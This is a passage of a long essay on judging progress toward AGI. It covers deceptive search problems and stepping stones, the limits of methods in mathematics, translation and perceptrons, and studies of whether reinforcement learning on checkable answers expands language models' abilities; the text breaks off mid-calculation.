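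A result may instead supply tools, money or people for the work, as AI that speeds up AI research would. Video game sales paid for the development of graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once. Researchers later used these chips to train neural networks to recognise photographs, though better game graphics did not directly improve image recognition.

Researchers may also learn something about the problem from a result, even a failed one. In 1847 Gabriel Lamé announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. His proof wrongly assumed that certain numbers factor into primes in only one way. The attempt settled no new case of the theorem, but mathematicians learned from the dispute over it what a proof along those lines would have to repair.

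Finally, a result may do none of this and only be closer to the goal on some measure. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, describe a two-legged robot learning to walk. If its trainers reward the distance it covers, the controller that falls the farthest may win early on, because it beats one that collapses on the spot. But a long fall is not a component of walking, funds no further work and teaches nobody how to keep the robot upright.

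So how near a result is to the goal on the usual measure doesn't determine whether it is a part, a resource or a lesson, and one result can be several of these at once. A record benchmark score is always nearer on one measure, the benchmark itself. If the developers reached it with a training technique that later systems reuse, they have also found a part. If the record brings in investors, it is a resource, whether or not the technique is useful.

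### The distance left and the distance guessed

Computer scientists who study search have exact terms for the difference between being near a goal and looking near it. A state is any situation the searcher can be in, and each move between states has a cost. The true remaining cost from state s, written h\*(s), is the total cost of the lowest-cost path from s to the goal. The searcher usually doesn't know h\*(s), because finding it means solving the problem, so it relies on a heuristic h(s), an estimate of h\*(s) that it can calculate without finding the path.

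In the maze below, S is the start and X is the exit. Each move to a neighbouring square adds 1 to the path length, and the searcher estimates the remaining length by the straight-line distance to X.

```
+---+---+---+---+---+
| D   E   F   G   H |
+   +---+---+---+   +
| S   A   B   C | X |
+---+---+---+---+---+
```

Square C touches the exit, but a wall separates them. The only way out is up to D, along the top and down from H.

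| Square | S | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance h | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.1 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 | 1 | 0 |
| True remaining cost h\* | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the searcher uses hill-climbing, which means it always moves to the neighbouring square with the smallest h and stops when no neighbour has a smaller h than its current square. From S it can go to A, where h is 3, or to D, where h is 4.1, so it chooses A and rejects D, which was the stepping stone. It then goes from A to B and from B to C. The only neighbour of C is B, which has a larger h, so the searcher stops there. Each of its three moves brought it one unit closer to the exit in a straight line but added one to the number of moves it still needed.

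C is a local optimum, a state that scores better than all its neighbours but is not the goal. The searcher gets stuck there partly because it has no memory. A reader commenting on the book review suggests using A\*, a standard algorithm that adds the distance already travelled to the estimated distance remaining and keeps a list of squares it has seen but not yet explored. In this maze A\* also tries A, B and C first, because each has a total of 4. It then returns to D, whose total is 5.1, and follows the top row to the exit. A\* uses the same heuristic that stopped the hill-climber, but it reaches the exit after exploring only three unnecessary squares.

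The example also shows how a lesson differs from a part. After A\* has explored C, the shortest path from S is still six moves long, so exploring the dead end hasn't changed h\*. But the searcher now knows that one route doesn't work, so it will waste less effort. For a searcher without a map, the effort that matters is what it will actually spend, including on mistakes. Parts and resources reduce the effort the best path requires, while lessons bring the searcher's own effort closer to that minimum.

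### Deceptive problems

Lehman and Stanley work in evolutionary computation, where a program keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each one's fitness, copies the better ones with random changes, and repeats. They call a problem deceptive if following the fitness score leads a reasonable algorithm of this kind to local optima, so that it doesn't reach the goal in a reasonable time. They borrow the everyday example of a woven finger trap. To free your fingers, you first have to push them together, even though pulling them apart seems more direct.

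Jones and Forrest, in *Genetic Algorithms and Heuristic Search*, observed that a fitness score plays the same role as a heuristic, so one can judge it by how well it tracks the true distance to a solution. Their measure is the fitness-distance correlation. Take a sample of states, record the fitness f and the distance d to the nearest solution for each, and calculate

r = cov(f, d) / (σ_f σ_d),

where cov is the covariance and σ_f and σ_d are the standard deviations. If higher fitness is better, an ideal score has r = −1, since fitness rises steadily as the distance shrinks. A value near 0 means that the score gives little direction, and a positive value means that it tends to point away from the solution. Jones, in *Evolutionary Algorithms, Fitness Landscapes and Search*, found the measure remarkably reliable at predicting which problems from the literature were hard for a genetic algorithm.

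For the small maze, if f is minus the straight-line distance and d is h\*, r is about −0.4 over all ten squares, which looks moderately encouraging. However, the score is almost perfect along the top row to the exit (r = −0.99) and exactly wrong in the corridor from S to C (r = +1), the half of the maze where the searcher begins. Similarly, a benchmark may rank most systems sensibly and still mislead people about the next step from where they are.

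The measure has a more serious limitation when applied to AGI. Forrest and Jones state that it predicts difficulty for problems whose best solutions are already known. Without a known solution, there are no distances to correlate with the scores.

### Searching for novelty

Lehman and Stanley evolved controllers for simulated robots in two walled mazes to find out how much a deceptive score can harm a search. Each robot had six sensors that measured the distance to walls and four that showed the rough direction of the goal. A small neural network turned these readings into movement, and the algorithm evolved 250 networks at a time. It was searching for a network that could steer through the maze, so knowing the route, which A\* could find from a map, would not have been enough. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) therefore describes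 the maze as a metaphor for search in general and warns against reading it as path-planning.

The researchers kept the algorithm and its settings fixed and changed only the score. Under one rule, a network scored higher the closer its robot ended to the goal. Under the rule they call novelty search, the goal played no part in the score. A network whose robot finished at x received

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ),

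the average distance from x to the k nearest finishing points of other robots, both current ones and a stored selection of earlier ones. A robot that reached an unvisited corner therefore did well, even if the corner was far from the goal. As a control, the researchers also gave out scores at random. They ran each rule 40 times on each maze, allowing up to 250,000 trials of individual robots per run.

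| What the score rewarded | Runs that solved the medium maze | Runs that solved the hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Ending near the goal | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Ending somewhere new | 40 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Nothing (random scores) | 21 of 40 | 4 of 40 |

The goal-based score was useful on the medium maze, but it needed about 56,000 trials on average, compared with about 18,000 for novelty search. On the hard maze, where robots had to pass through regions of much lower fitness, the goal-based score did no better than chance. Novelty search also did better with the walking robot. Its best walkers covered 4.0 m on average over 50 runs, compared with 2.9 m when the score rewarded distance.

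Novelty search had some guidance. The researchers chose to compare robots by where they finished, which is also what matters for reaching a place. When they instead compared robots only by how far they finished from the goal, so that two robots on opposite sides of it could count as the same, only 11 of 40 runs solved the hard maze. The outer walls also helped. With two of them removed, robots could score as novel by wandering off into empty space, and novelty search solved the maze in 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 of 100 for search using the goal-based score.

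Lehman and Stanley had designed their mazes to contain tempting dead ends, which might have produced the result. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) tested the methods on 360 randomly generated mazes with shortest paths of varying length. Each method ran ten times on each maze, this time evolving small programs instead of neural networks. Novelty search again solved significantly more mazes. But all the methods did worse as the mazes got harder, and few mazes with a shortest path longer than 80 steps were reliably solved by any method. Ignoring the goal helped novelty search avoid dead ends, but it did not reduce the size of the search.

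Deceptive mazes remain a standard test in this field, and *Novelty Search with Cross-Task Collaborative Discovery* (2026) uses them. They show that a plausible measure of nearness to the goal can be worthless as a guide. It is harder to establish how often this happens outside mazes.

### Stepping stones that look like something else

Stanley and Lehman argue in *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* that great achievements rarely come from measuring progress toward a fixed goal. In the opening chapter, *Questioning Objectives* (2015), they explain that the stepping stones to a great discovery often appear unrelated to it. Someone trying to build a computer a thousand years ago would hardly have started with vacuum tubes, and someone looking for the ancestors of humans would hardly have picked out a flatworm.

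Lehman and Stanley's favourite evidence comes from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from a set of random variations. Other visitors could continue from any published picture. People found recognisable cars, butterflies and faces, but the recent ancestors of these pictures mostly looked like something else, and visitors had kept them because they appealed in some other way. Visitors who set out to breed a particular kind of picture were often frustrated. Lehman and Stanley also cite a later experiment in which researchers set pictures visitors had already found as targets, and the site's own algorithm could not effectively find them again.

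The examples support the claim that stepping stones often don't resemble the goal, but they don't show that resemblance is useless as a clue, because they work backward from successes. In an invented example, a field has 1,000 results. Ten resemble the goal, and 4 of those are stepping stones. Of the other 990, 16 are stepping stones. Then 80% of the stepping stones don't resemble the goal, which is consistent with the book's claim. Yet a result that resembles the goal has a 40% chance of being a stepping stone, compared with less than 2% for one that doesn't. To compare these chances for real discoveries, one would also have to count the many curiosities that led nowhere.

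Aiming at the goal also worked in the last stage of the computer's development. By the 1940s engineers knew they needed fast electronic switches, and they picked tubes for that purpose. Stanley and Lehman can accept this, since they object only to objectives that are many steps away. Their argument still weakens two common arguments about AI: that language models can't be stepping stones because they work so unlike a brain, and that they must be stepping stones because their answers sound human.

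### Digital organisms that needed the simpler steps

An experiment on evolution shows the opposite danger, that of rewarding only the goal itself. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) describes populations of digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processing time. Organisms that performed certain logic functions on strings of 32 zeros and ones ran faster, and so multiplied faster.

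The hardest of the nine functions was EQU ("equals"), which outputs a 1 wherever two strings agree and a 0 wherever they differ. The organisms had only one built-in logic operation, nand, which gives 0 when both inputs are 1 and otherwise gives 1. EQU requires at least five nand operations, combined with other instructions. The reward doubled with each extra nand a function required, from a factor of 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU. Each population began with 3,600 copies of an ancestor that could reproduce but could not perform any logic function.

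| Functions that earned a reward | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| All except one or two of the simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The populations in the last row failed even though they tested more genomes, about 21.5 million different ones on average, compared with 12.2 million where every function earned a reward. There are about 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of the ancestor's length, and without rewards for simpler functions, nothing kept the useful fragments in the population.

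Lenski and colleagues took the first organism to perform EQU in one population and disabled its 60 instructions one at a time. They found that 35 were necessary for EQU, and that the organism also needed 22 of those 35 for simpler functions. Evolution had therefore reused parts of the simpler functions to build EQU. In 20 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, the mutation that produced it also broke at least one function that the parent could perform.

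Even so, no single simpler function was required. Each of the eight was missing from the immediate parent of the first EQU organism in at least one population. In each of the 36 environments where one or two functions went unrewarded, EQU still evolved in at least one population. A stepping stone can therefore make a goal easier to reach without being necessary for it.

Some of the mutations that EQU depended on were harmful when they appeared, so an observer who judged each step by its fitness would have called them mistakes. In the population that the researchers studied most closely, the mutation just before EQU destroyed the ability to perform NAND, one of the simplest functions, and cut the organism's fitness by more than half. Only two individuals ever had that genome. The next mutation in their line produced EQU, and when the researchers reversed the harmful one, EQU disappeared. Across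 the 23 successful populations, the mutation immediately before EQU was harmful in five cases, and in three of these, EQU depended on it.

Lenski and colleagues anticipated the complaint that they had rigged the experiment by choosing a complex function that can be built from simpler, rewarded ones. They replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. That answers the doubt about evolution well, but it is less reassuring to someone choosing benchmarks on the way to AGI. The experimenters knew beforehand that the simpler functions could combine into EQU, and nobody knows which simpler capabilities would combine into AGI.

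### When rewards along the way help

The two experiments seem to support opposite conclusions because they rewarded different things. Lehman and Stanley's goal-based score rewarded a robot for being close to its target in the maze. Lenski and colleagues rewarded organisms for performing simpler functions in full, which preserved instructions that could later become part of EQU. They didn't measure how close an output came to EQU, so an organism that got 31 of the 32 digits right received nothing for it.

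The populations rewarded for EQU alone lacked guidance rather than being misled. Until an organism performed EQU, the scoring rule gave every failed attempt at logic the same score. A team that refuses to use any intermediate measure, for fear of following a bad one, is in the same position unless it has some other guide.

Whether rewarding an intermediate result helps therefore depends mainly on whether what earns the reward also reduces the work left to reach the goal. It did in the digital organisms, which reused what had earned earlier rewards. In the corridor from S to C, every step increased the remaining work, even though the searcher's score improved on each move until it stopped. So we can't tell from the size of the reward or the regularity of the gains whether the remaining work is shrinking.

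It also matters how many harmful steps in a row the search can survive. The organisms with the harmful mutation needed only one further mutation to recover. As a crude calculation, suppose that a line of descent has one chance in ten of surviving each harmful step. Its chance of surviving six in a row is then one in a million. Searchers can improve these odds by keeping candidates that currently score badly. *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration Problems* (Lehman, Clune and Stanley, 2018) presents an algorithm for video games with rare or deceptive rewards. Go-Explore stores the different situations it has reached and returns to them to explore further.

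There is less evidence for a real technology than for digital organisms. Engineers can test whether a system needs a component by rebuilding the system without it, much as Lenski and colleagues disabled instructions. But they can't rerun the history of AI fifty times with one benchmark left out, so they may still not know whether researchers would have found another route to the same capability.

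### Researchers can look at the maze

An important limit of the comparison with search is that researchers, unlike blind mutations, can use their understanding of a problem to choose what to try. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) remarks that a human observer can see directly where such a maze is deceptive. Likewise, someone who understands how a finger trap works pushes inward at once, although this seems to make things worse. Researchers can accept a lower score for a good reason, and they can learn why an attempt failed.

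Ruml argues in *The Logic of Benchmarking* that evaluation should serve this purpose. Researchers should use experiments on search algorithms to explain how an algorithm behaves and to build models that predict its performance, rather than chase record results on toy problems. Such a model gives them information about how much work remains, which a score alone cannot do. If researchers know why a method succeeds on small mazes, they can work out whether the reason still holds on large ones.

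For a long time, rival methods often matched or beat neural networks on standard tests. A small group of researchers kept working on neural networks because they had reason to think the networks would improve with more data and computing power. If the field had strictly kept only the leading method at each point, neural networks would have been abandoned before graphics processors made them practical.

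This objection is right about the maze but only partly right about AGI. The observer can spot the dead end because they have a map, while researchers have only partial theories of how to reach general intelligence and disagree about them. The people who persisted with neural networks turned out to be right, but others persisted just as stubbornly with methods that never recovered, and they also felt they understood what they were doing. Scores also influence which ideas get funded and published, a complaint Stanley and Lehman make about AI research. A researcher may see a good reason to pursue an idea that lowers the score, but still has to persuade a reviewer who sees only the lower score.

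## Limits of a method, real and mistaken

A researcher who wants to stay with a method that scores badly, or leave one that scores well, needs to estimate how much each could improve. Anyone who claims that a method has a limit has to say what counts as the same method and what people may change while improving it.

Heat engines show why. An engine takes in heat from a source at temperature T_h and releases waste heat at a lower temperature T_c, both in kelvin, which count from absolute zero. It can turn at most the fraction

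1 − T_c/T_h

of the heat into work. With steam at 600 kelvin and cooling water at 300, the ceiling is 50%, and better valves only bring the engine closer to it. A boiler that withstands 900 kelvin raises the ceiling to 67%. A fuel cell makes electricity from fuel without being a heat engine, so the formula doesn't apply to it. Someone who looked at the 600-kelvin engine and announced that nobody would ever get more than half the energy out of fuel would be right about the engine in its present form, but wrong about heat engines and about the whole field of getting power from fuel.

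The engine's ceiling is a physical limit, like the one on jumping with human legs. A ceiling can also be established by a mathematical proof, or by a clear understanding of what the method lacks. A chess program that receives only a picture of the board can't always determine whether castling is legal, because that depends on whether the king or the rook has already moved. No amount of training on pictures will fix this, but giving the program a list of the earlier moves will.

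A record of failure is weaker evidence that a method has a ceiling below the goal. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance of such a ceiling, and that without one, each year of work has a 10% chance of success. After ten years of failure, you should raise the probability of a ceiling to 74%. Even that is too high if conditions are improving, because failures on slow computers are weak evidence of how the method will perform on fast ones.

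### The gap between primes

Number theory has a good example of a real limit: mathematicians worked out what one family of methods could not do and still made major progress with it. The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Until 2013, nobody had proved even that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within some fixed distance of each other, however large. That year, Yitang Zhang proved it for a distance of 70 million.

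An open online collaboration cut the distance to 4,680, James Maynard cut it to 600 with a more flexible method, and the collaboration extended his work to reach 246 (Polymath, 2014, *Variants of the Selberg sieve, and bounded intervals containing many primes*). Under an unproved conjecture about how evenly certain sequences are spread among remainders, the distance falls to 6. Anyone who plotted these records would have expected the next few to reach 2.

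All these results rely on sieves, which strike out multiples of small numbers and estimate how many primes are left. A sieve works from totals, such as how many numbers in a range are divisible by 7 or leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 10. Atle Selberg found that such totals can't be used to tell whether a number has an odd or an even number of prime factors, a limit known as the parity problem.

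To see how it blocks a proof, count prime factors with repeats, so that 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Let λ(n) be +1 if n has an even number of them and −1 if it has an odd number. A prime has one, so for twin primes λ(n)λ(n + 2) = (−1)(−1) = 1. Now give each n the weight

ω(n) = 1 − λ(n)λ(n + 2),

which is 0 when n and n + 2 match in parity and 2 when they don't.

| n | n + 2 | Number of prime factors | Weight |
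|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 13 | 1 and 1 | 0 |
| 14 | 16 | 2 and 4 | 0 |
| 13 | 15 | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 10 | 3 and 2 | 2 |

Every twin prime pair gets weight 0, so the weighted list contains no twin primes. Mathematicians expect matches and mismatches to be about equally common, including among the multiples of 7 or any other group that a sieve counts. Doubling the weight of half the numbers and deleting the other half should therefore leave the totals almost unchanged. An argument that uses only these totals can't prove that twin primes exist, because it would also prove that the weighted list contains them, which is false.

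A similar weight removes all pairs of primes that differ by 2 or 4. This fails for a difference of 6 because at least two of the numbers n, n + 2 and n + 6 must match in the parity of their number of prime factors, so no weight of this kind can exclude every pair at once. Polymath concludes that 6 is the best bound that sieves alone can give. The project calls this argument "somewhat informal and heuristic", since it relies on λ behaving as randomly as people expect. The argument is therefore not quite a strict proof, but it is much stronger than a record of failed attempts.

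It also applies only to sieves that use this kind of total. Polymath explained that a richer kind, which includes sums over products of two numbers, would very likely lead to a proof of the conjecture, but knew of no plausible way to obtain it for twin primes. John Friedlander and Henryk Iwaniec obtained such totals for a different problem and proved that infinitely many primes have the form a² + b⁴.

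Mathematicians also met a limit that applied to only one form of the sieve method. In May 2013 the blog post *twin primes are useful* (2013) passed on a comment by Mark Lewko that the mechanism of Zhang's proof could not on its own get the distance between primes below 16, and did not get round the obstacle to going below 6, which applies to sieves in general. Before Zhang, other researchers had reached 16 by assuming a conjecture about the distribution of primes. Maynard soon reached 12 under the same assumption by changing the sieve.

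The partial results were valuable despite the barrier. An article in the mathematics magazine Plus quotes the view that going from infinity to 70 million was "an absolutely huge breakthrough", since there had been no bound before. Maynard's sieve also worked for groups of three, four or more primes, and so set world records in new categories, according to Science News' *Twin primes and prime bunches in mathematicians’ crosshairs*. Other mathematicians then applied the technique to other problems. It was a stepping stone toward many results, whether or not it eventually helps prove the twin prime conjecture, which Maynard's *The twin prime conjecture?* still described as open in 2019.

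Maynard's survey *Gaps between primes* (2019) is also careful about limits that nobody has proved. For k suitable expressions, such as n, n + 2 and n + 6 when k is 3, his sieve shows that a number of them growing like log k are prime together for infinitely many n. The parity problem prevents sieves from showing this for half of them. When k is large, the range between log k and k/2 is enormous. Maynard expects that current types of sieve can't get much further into that range, but writes that he has no proof of an obstruction.

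### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, from whom Dreyfus took the first-step fallacy, was less careful about separating what he expected from what he had shown. *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) rests on a short story in which Little John looks for his toy box and finds it in the pen. A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so.

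Readers take "pen" to mean a playpen because they know roughly how big toy boxes and writing pens are. Checking the neighbouring words is not enough, because "The pen was in the inkstand" and "The inkstand was in the pen" contain the same words but need different translations of "pen".

When Bar-Hillel presented this argument, colleagues usually asked why nobody could give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a universal encyclopedia, which he called "utterly chimerical". Someone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, and so on without end. People infer such facts instead of storing them. Bar-Hillel allowed that a machine might do the same, but he had seen no serious proposal for how to build one that did.

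He was right that translation requires knowledge of the world and that the programs of 1960 had none. But he based his claim that nobody could supply it only on the lack of proposals and his assumption that people would have to prepare the knowledge for the machine. Language models acquire much of it by learning to predict the next word across an enormous body of text, so nobody has to enter facts such as the size of a toy box.

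Given the whole story, current models usually choose the playpen. This would be weak evidence on its own, because linguists have discussed the sentence for more than sixty years and their explanations are in the training text. But in 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of many sentences with the same difficulty. In one, a trophy doesn't fit in a suitcase because it is too big, and the system has to work out what "it" refers to. By about 2020 the best language models got roughly nine in ten right.

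The solution came from statistical methods, which Bar-Hillel distrusted. His main survey, *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960), has a section criticising the "overestimation of statistics". In 1949 Warren Weaver, an early promoter of machine translation, had suggested that enough surrounding words would settle a word's meaning. Bar-Hillel replied that this was true only for intelligent readers. Each was partly right. The surrounding words do usually settle the meaning, but only for a system that has already learned a great deal from other text.

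Bar-Hillel also warned that quick early gains don't mean little work remains. A program might reduce the possible versions of a twenty-word Russian sentence from tens of thousands to about eighty. That looks like more than 99% of the job, but he expected the rest to take many times the effort already spent. His warning proved sound, since good machine translation took another half-century. But he then went beyond predicting difficulty and claimed there was a permanent limit, saying that a few percent would stay beyond "every conceivable effort".

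Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) made the same jump from the limits of existing methods to the limits of the whole field. He reported the view that machine translation had reached an impasse and would probably need "a radical change in the whole approach", which was right about the methods of the time. But he also thought it quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of work by qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. Today's systems do at least approach that quality. Other experts did little to help separate the two claims. Oettinger (1963), who worked on machine translation himself, agreed with the main outlines of Bar-Hillel's critique.

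### A theorem about one layer

In 1969, a year after his attack on Dreyfus, Seymour Papert published a book with Marvin Minsky about the limits of perceptrons, simple learning machines that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had developed in the 1950s. Unlike Bar-Hillel, they supported their claims with theorems.

The simplest perceptron takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1. It multiplies them by weights and outputs 1 if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts w₁, w₂ and t. Suppose we want the output to be 1 when exactly one input is 1, a function that engineers call XOR. The four possible inputs give four requirements:

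- For 0 and 0, the output must be 0, so 0 ≤ t.
- For 1 and 0, the output must be 1, so w₁ > t.
- For 0 and 1, the output must be 1, so w₂ > t.
- For 1 and 1, the output must be 0, so w₁ + w₂ ≤ t.

Adding the two middle requirements gives w₁ + w₂ > 2t. Since t is not negative, 2t is at least t, so w₁ + w₂ > t, which contradicts the last requirement. No weights meet all the requirements, so no training method can find them.

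Minsky and Papert proved more general results about perceptrons that examine pictures through many small detectors. To tell whether a picture has an odd number of black dots, for example, at least one detector must cover the whole picture. Their theorems remain true, and they apply to a single layer of adjustable weights. With one more layer, XOR is easy. One unit outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5, and another outputs 1 if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5; otherwise each outputs 0. A final unit subtracts the second output from the first and outputs 1 if the result is greater than 0.5, which happens only when exactly one input is 1.

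People already knew in 1969 that networks with several layers could compute such functions, but they had no good way to train them. Minsky and Papert wrote that they suspected extending the work to more layers would be sterile, an intuitive judgment they left for others to confirm or reject. Many readers nevertheless took the book as a verdict on all neural networks, and it contributed to a long decline in interest. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised backpropagation, which developers still use to train language models. It calculates how much each weight in each layer contributed to an error.

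The perceptron's limit was real. A larger single layer of the same kind would not have removed it, and neither would more data or faster machines. But researchers who gave up on neural networks because of this limit were wrong.

### Deep Blue and the reach of a method

Critics of chess programs made the opposite mistake when they expected tree search to stall below the level of the best players. IBM's Deep Blue used special chips to examine about 200 million positions a second, and scored them by rules its engineers had worked out with help from grandmasters. In May 1997 it beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ games to 2½, so any limit on how well its method could play chess was above the level needed to reach the goal.

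Deep Blue's success did not carry over to other tasks. Its chips generated chess moves, and its scoring rules assessed features such as pawns and king safety. Neither was of use even in Go, another board game in which both players see everything. Nobody managed to write scoring rules for Go that worked nearly as well, and programs did not beat the best Go players until 2016, when AlphaGo combined search with neural networks that had learned to judge positions. A year later, AlphaZero used one learning algorithm for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi.

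Search carried over to other games once researchers found a general way to judge positions, but Deep Blue's rules for judging chess positions did not. Even AlphaZero needed exact rules and a clear winner, which most human work lacks.

### Systems trained on human text

Perhaps the most important disputed limit today is the one on systems that learn from human writing. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written dialogue from 2025, Abram Demski remarked that it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped right around human level. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen answered that progress might well stop within the human range, because AI depends heavily on data and people produce most of it. Demski accepted this as a good and important point.

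He replied that developers have already changed the method twice, and that each change raised the ceiling. A model that only learns to predict human text can at best do what people can produce in large quantities. Developers then added training on people's judgments about which of several answers is better, which moved the ceiling, at best, to people's ability to tell good answers from bad ones. This ceiling is often higher, since most people can recognise a good joke they could not have written.

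The next change was reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems. The model tries each problem many times, the program grades the results, and training makes the successful reasoning more likely. For these problems the model no longer needs human examples or judges. Demski thinks this raises the limit further, and he assumes that some of the improvement will spread to tasks that nobody can grade so precisely.

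The argument from human data is not a strict proof, even for a model that only predicts text. If each writer has a 60% chance of getting any given question right, and errors are scattered at random, a model that always gives the most common answer will get nearly every question right, although none of the writers it learned from did. But this works only where most people already know the answer, so it can't produce new discoveries.

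### New abilities or sharper old ones

If training on checkable answers merely helps a model find answers it could already produce, then the human text it first learned from may still set the limit. To find out, researchers compare the trained model with its base model, which is the same model before this training, and give each many attempts. The measure pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, the chance of at least one success is

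1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. An ability that hardly shows on a normal test may therefore appear when the model has many tries.

In 2025 Yue and colleagues reported that trained models did better on the first attempt, but that base models caught up with them or overtook them when both had many attempts. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain one cause. A standard training algorithm takes a group of attempts at a problem, gives each a reward rᵢ of 1 or 0, and compares it with the group's average r̄:

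Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε),

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes attempts with a positive Aᵢ more likely. If every attempt fails, all the rewards and their average are 0, so every Aᵢ is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. The digital organisms rewarded for EQU alone were in much the same position.

In experiments on five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Cai and colleagues found that ordinary training lowered pass@256 by 0.5 percentage points on average. They then added three rounds of training in which the model first studied teacher-written solutions to 20 problems at the edge of its ability, then practised on problems of suitable difficulty. This raised pass@256 by 9.8 points over the base models. So the limit Yue and colleagues found applied to training without outside help. However, the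 most capable systems have no stronger model to learn from. If their help has to come from people, human knowledge may again limit them.

Rewarding partial success is another way to provide a signal. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* tests this on a small model that succeeded about 0.5% of the time at a task involving film quotations.

In the 2026 experiment, training failed when it rewarded only complete success, but raised the success rate to nearly 50% when it rewarded partial success. The paper presents this as evidence against the view that training only selects among existing abilities. But a model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in 256, so by the pass@k measure it would usually count as already having the ability.

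Improving old skills can also produce a new capability. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on single steps of invented algebra and tested them on problems with two to five steps. If the steps are independent, a model that gets each one right 30% of the time solves a five-step problem about 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). At 70% per step, it succeeds about 17% of the time. After training, 22.6% of the problems that the base models had never solved in 128 attempts became solvable at least one time in eight. However, the training made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some steps they had previously done well.

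Failing 128 times doesn't show that a model lacks an ability. If the base model succeeds on 0.2% of attempts, it would probably fail all 128 times but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 2,000. On long tasks, the success rate per step can determine whether a model ever succeeds in practice. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time completes a fifty-step task about 7 times in 10²⁷ attempts, while one that gets each step right 99% of the time completes it in about 60% of attempts. A language model also gives every possible next word at least a tiny probability, so in principle it could already write any text, including proofs that nobody has found. So calling an ability "old" means little without saying how many attempts the base model is allowed.

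Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for where in an answer reinforcement learning makes a difference. On 120 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then let the base model write the answers, but used the trained model's next word or word fragment wherever the two models' first choices differed. These substitutions affected about 4% of positions and recovered 90.5% of the gain.

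Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model always did, recovered 35%. But making the base model favour its own likelier answers brought no consistent gain on these problems. The base model could therefore write nearly all of a good solution, but could not reliably choose correctly at the few points that mattered. Zhang and colleagues write that it is still debated whether such training teaches new abilities or brings out existing ones.

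The answer may depend on the task. On factual questions, *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) finds that trained models clearly outperform their base models with up to 64 attempts, but that the lead is smaller at 256. This would be expected if training made facts easier to recall without adding new ones. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) claim that learning to use a search tool expanded the range of problems a model could solve. On questions that required using the results of one search to make the next, the trained model solved 81 of 100 within 64 attempts and the base model solved 77. The trained model solved five problems that the base model didn't, and failed one that the base model solved. If training had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the result is weak support for the claim.

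These experiments mostly used open models with about 2 to 12 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading companies' systems. They show that ordinary training on checkable answers can run into a limit set by the base model, and that hints, partial rewards or practice on single steps can move that limit. They don't show where that limit lies for the largest models, or how it compares with the best human performance.

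Even if research firmly established that such training only sharpens old abilities, that would not show that AI must stop near human level, because a sharpened model may do reliably what people manage only rarely. Benson-Tilsen's argument is strongest against models that only imitate human text, a method developers have already moved beyond. Against their present methods, it is strongest where nobody can check the answer, such as when deciding which scientific question is worth ten years of work. Extending the argument to the whole field would require showing that no future system could learn enough from experiments, simulations or its own attempts, and the fact that today's training text comes from humans does not show that.

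## Measuring how far is left to go

Even a method with no ceiling below the goal may have a long way to go, and people like to express the distance as a fraction. The summit of Mount Everest shows how much the fraction depends on what one counts. It stands 8.85 km above sea level, and the Moon is about 384,400 km away. By distance, a climber at the top has covered

8.85 / 384,400 ≈ 0.000023

of the trip, or about 0.002%.

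An engineer would rather count energy, because most of the work of reaching the Moon goes into getting away from the Earth. Lifting a mass m from the surface, at radius R, to a height h takes

E(h) = mgR × h/(R + h).

As h grows without limit, this approaches mgR, the energy it takes to escape from the Earth altogether. The climber's share is

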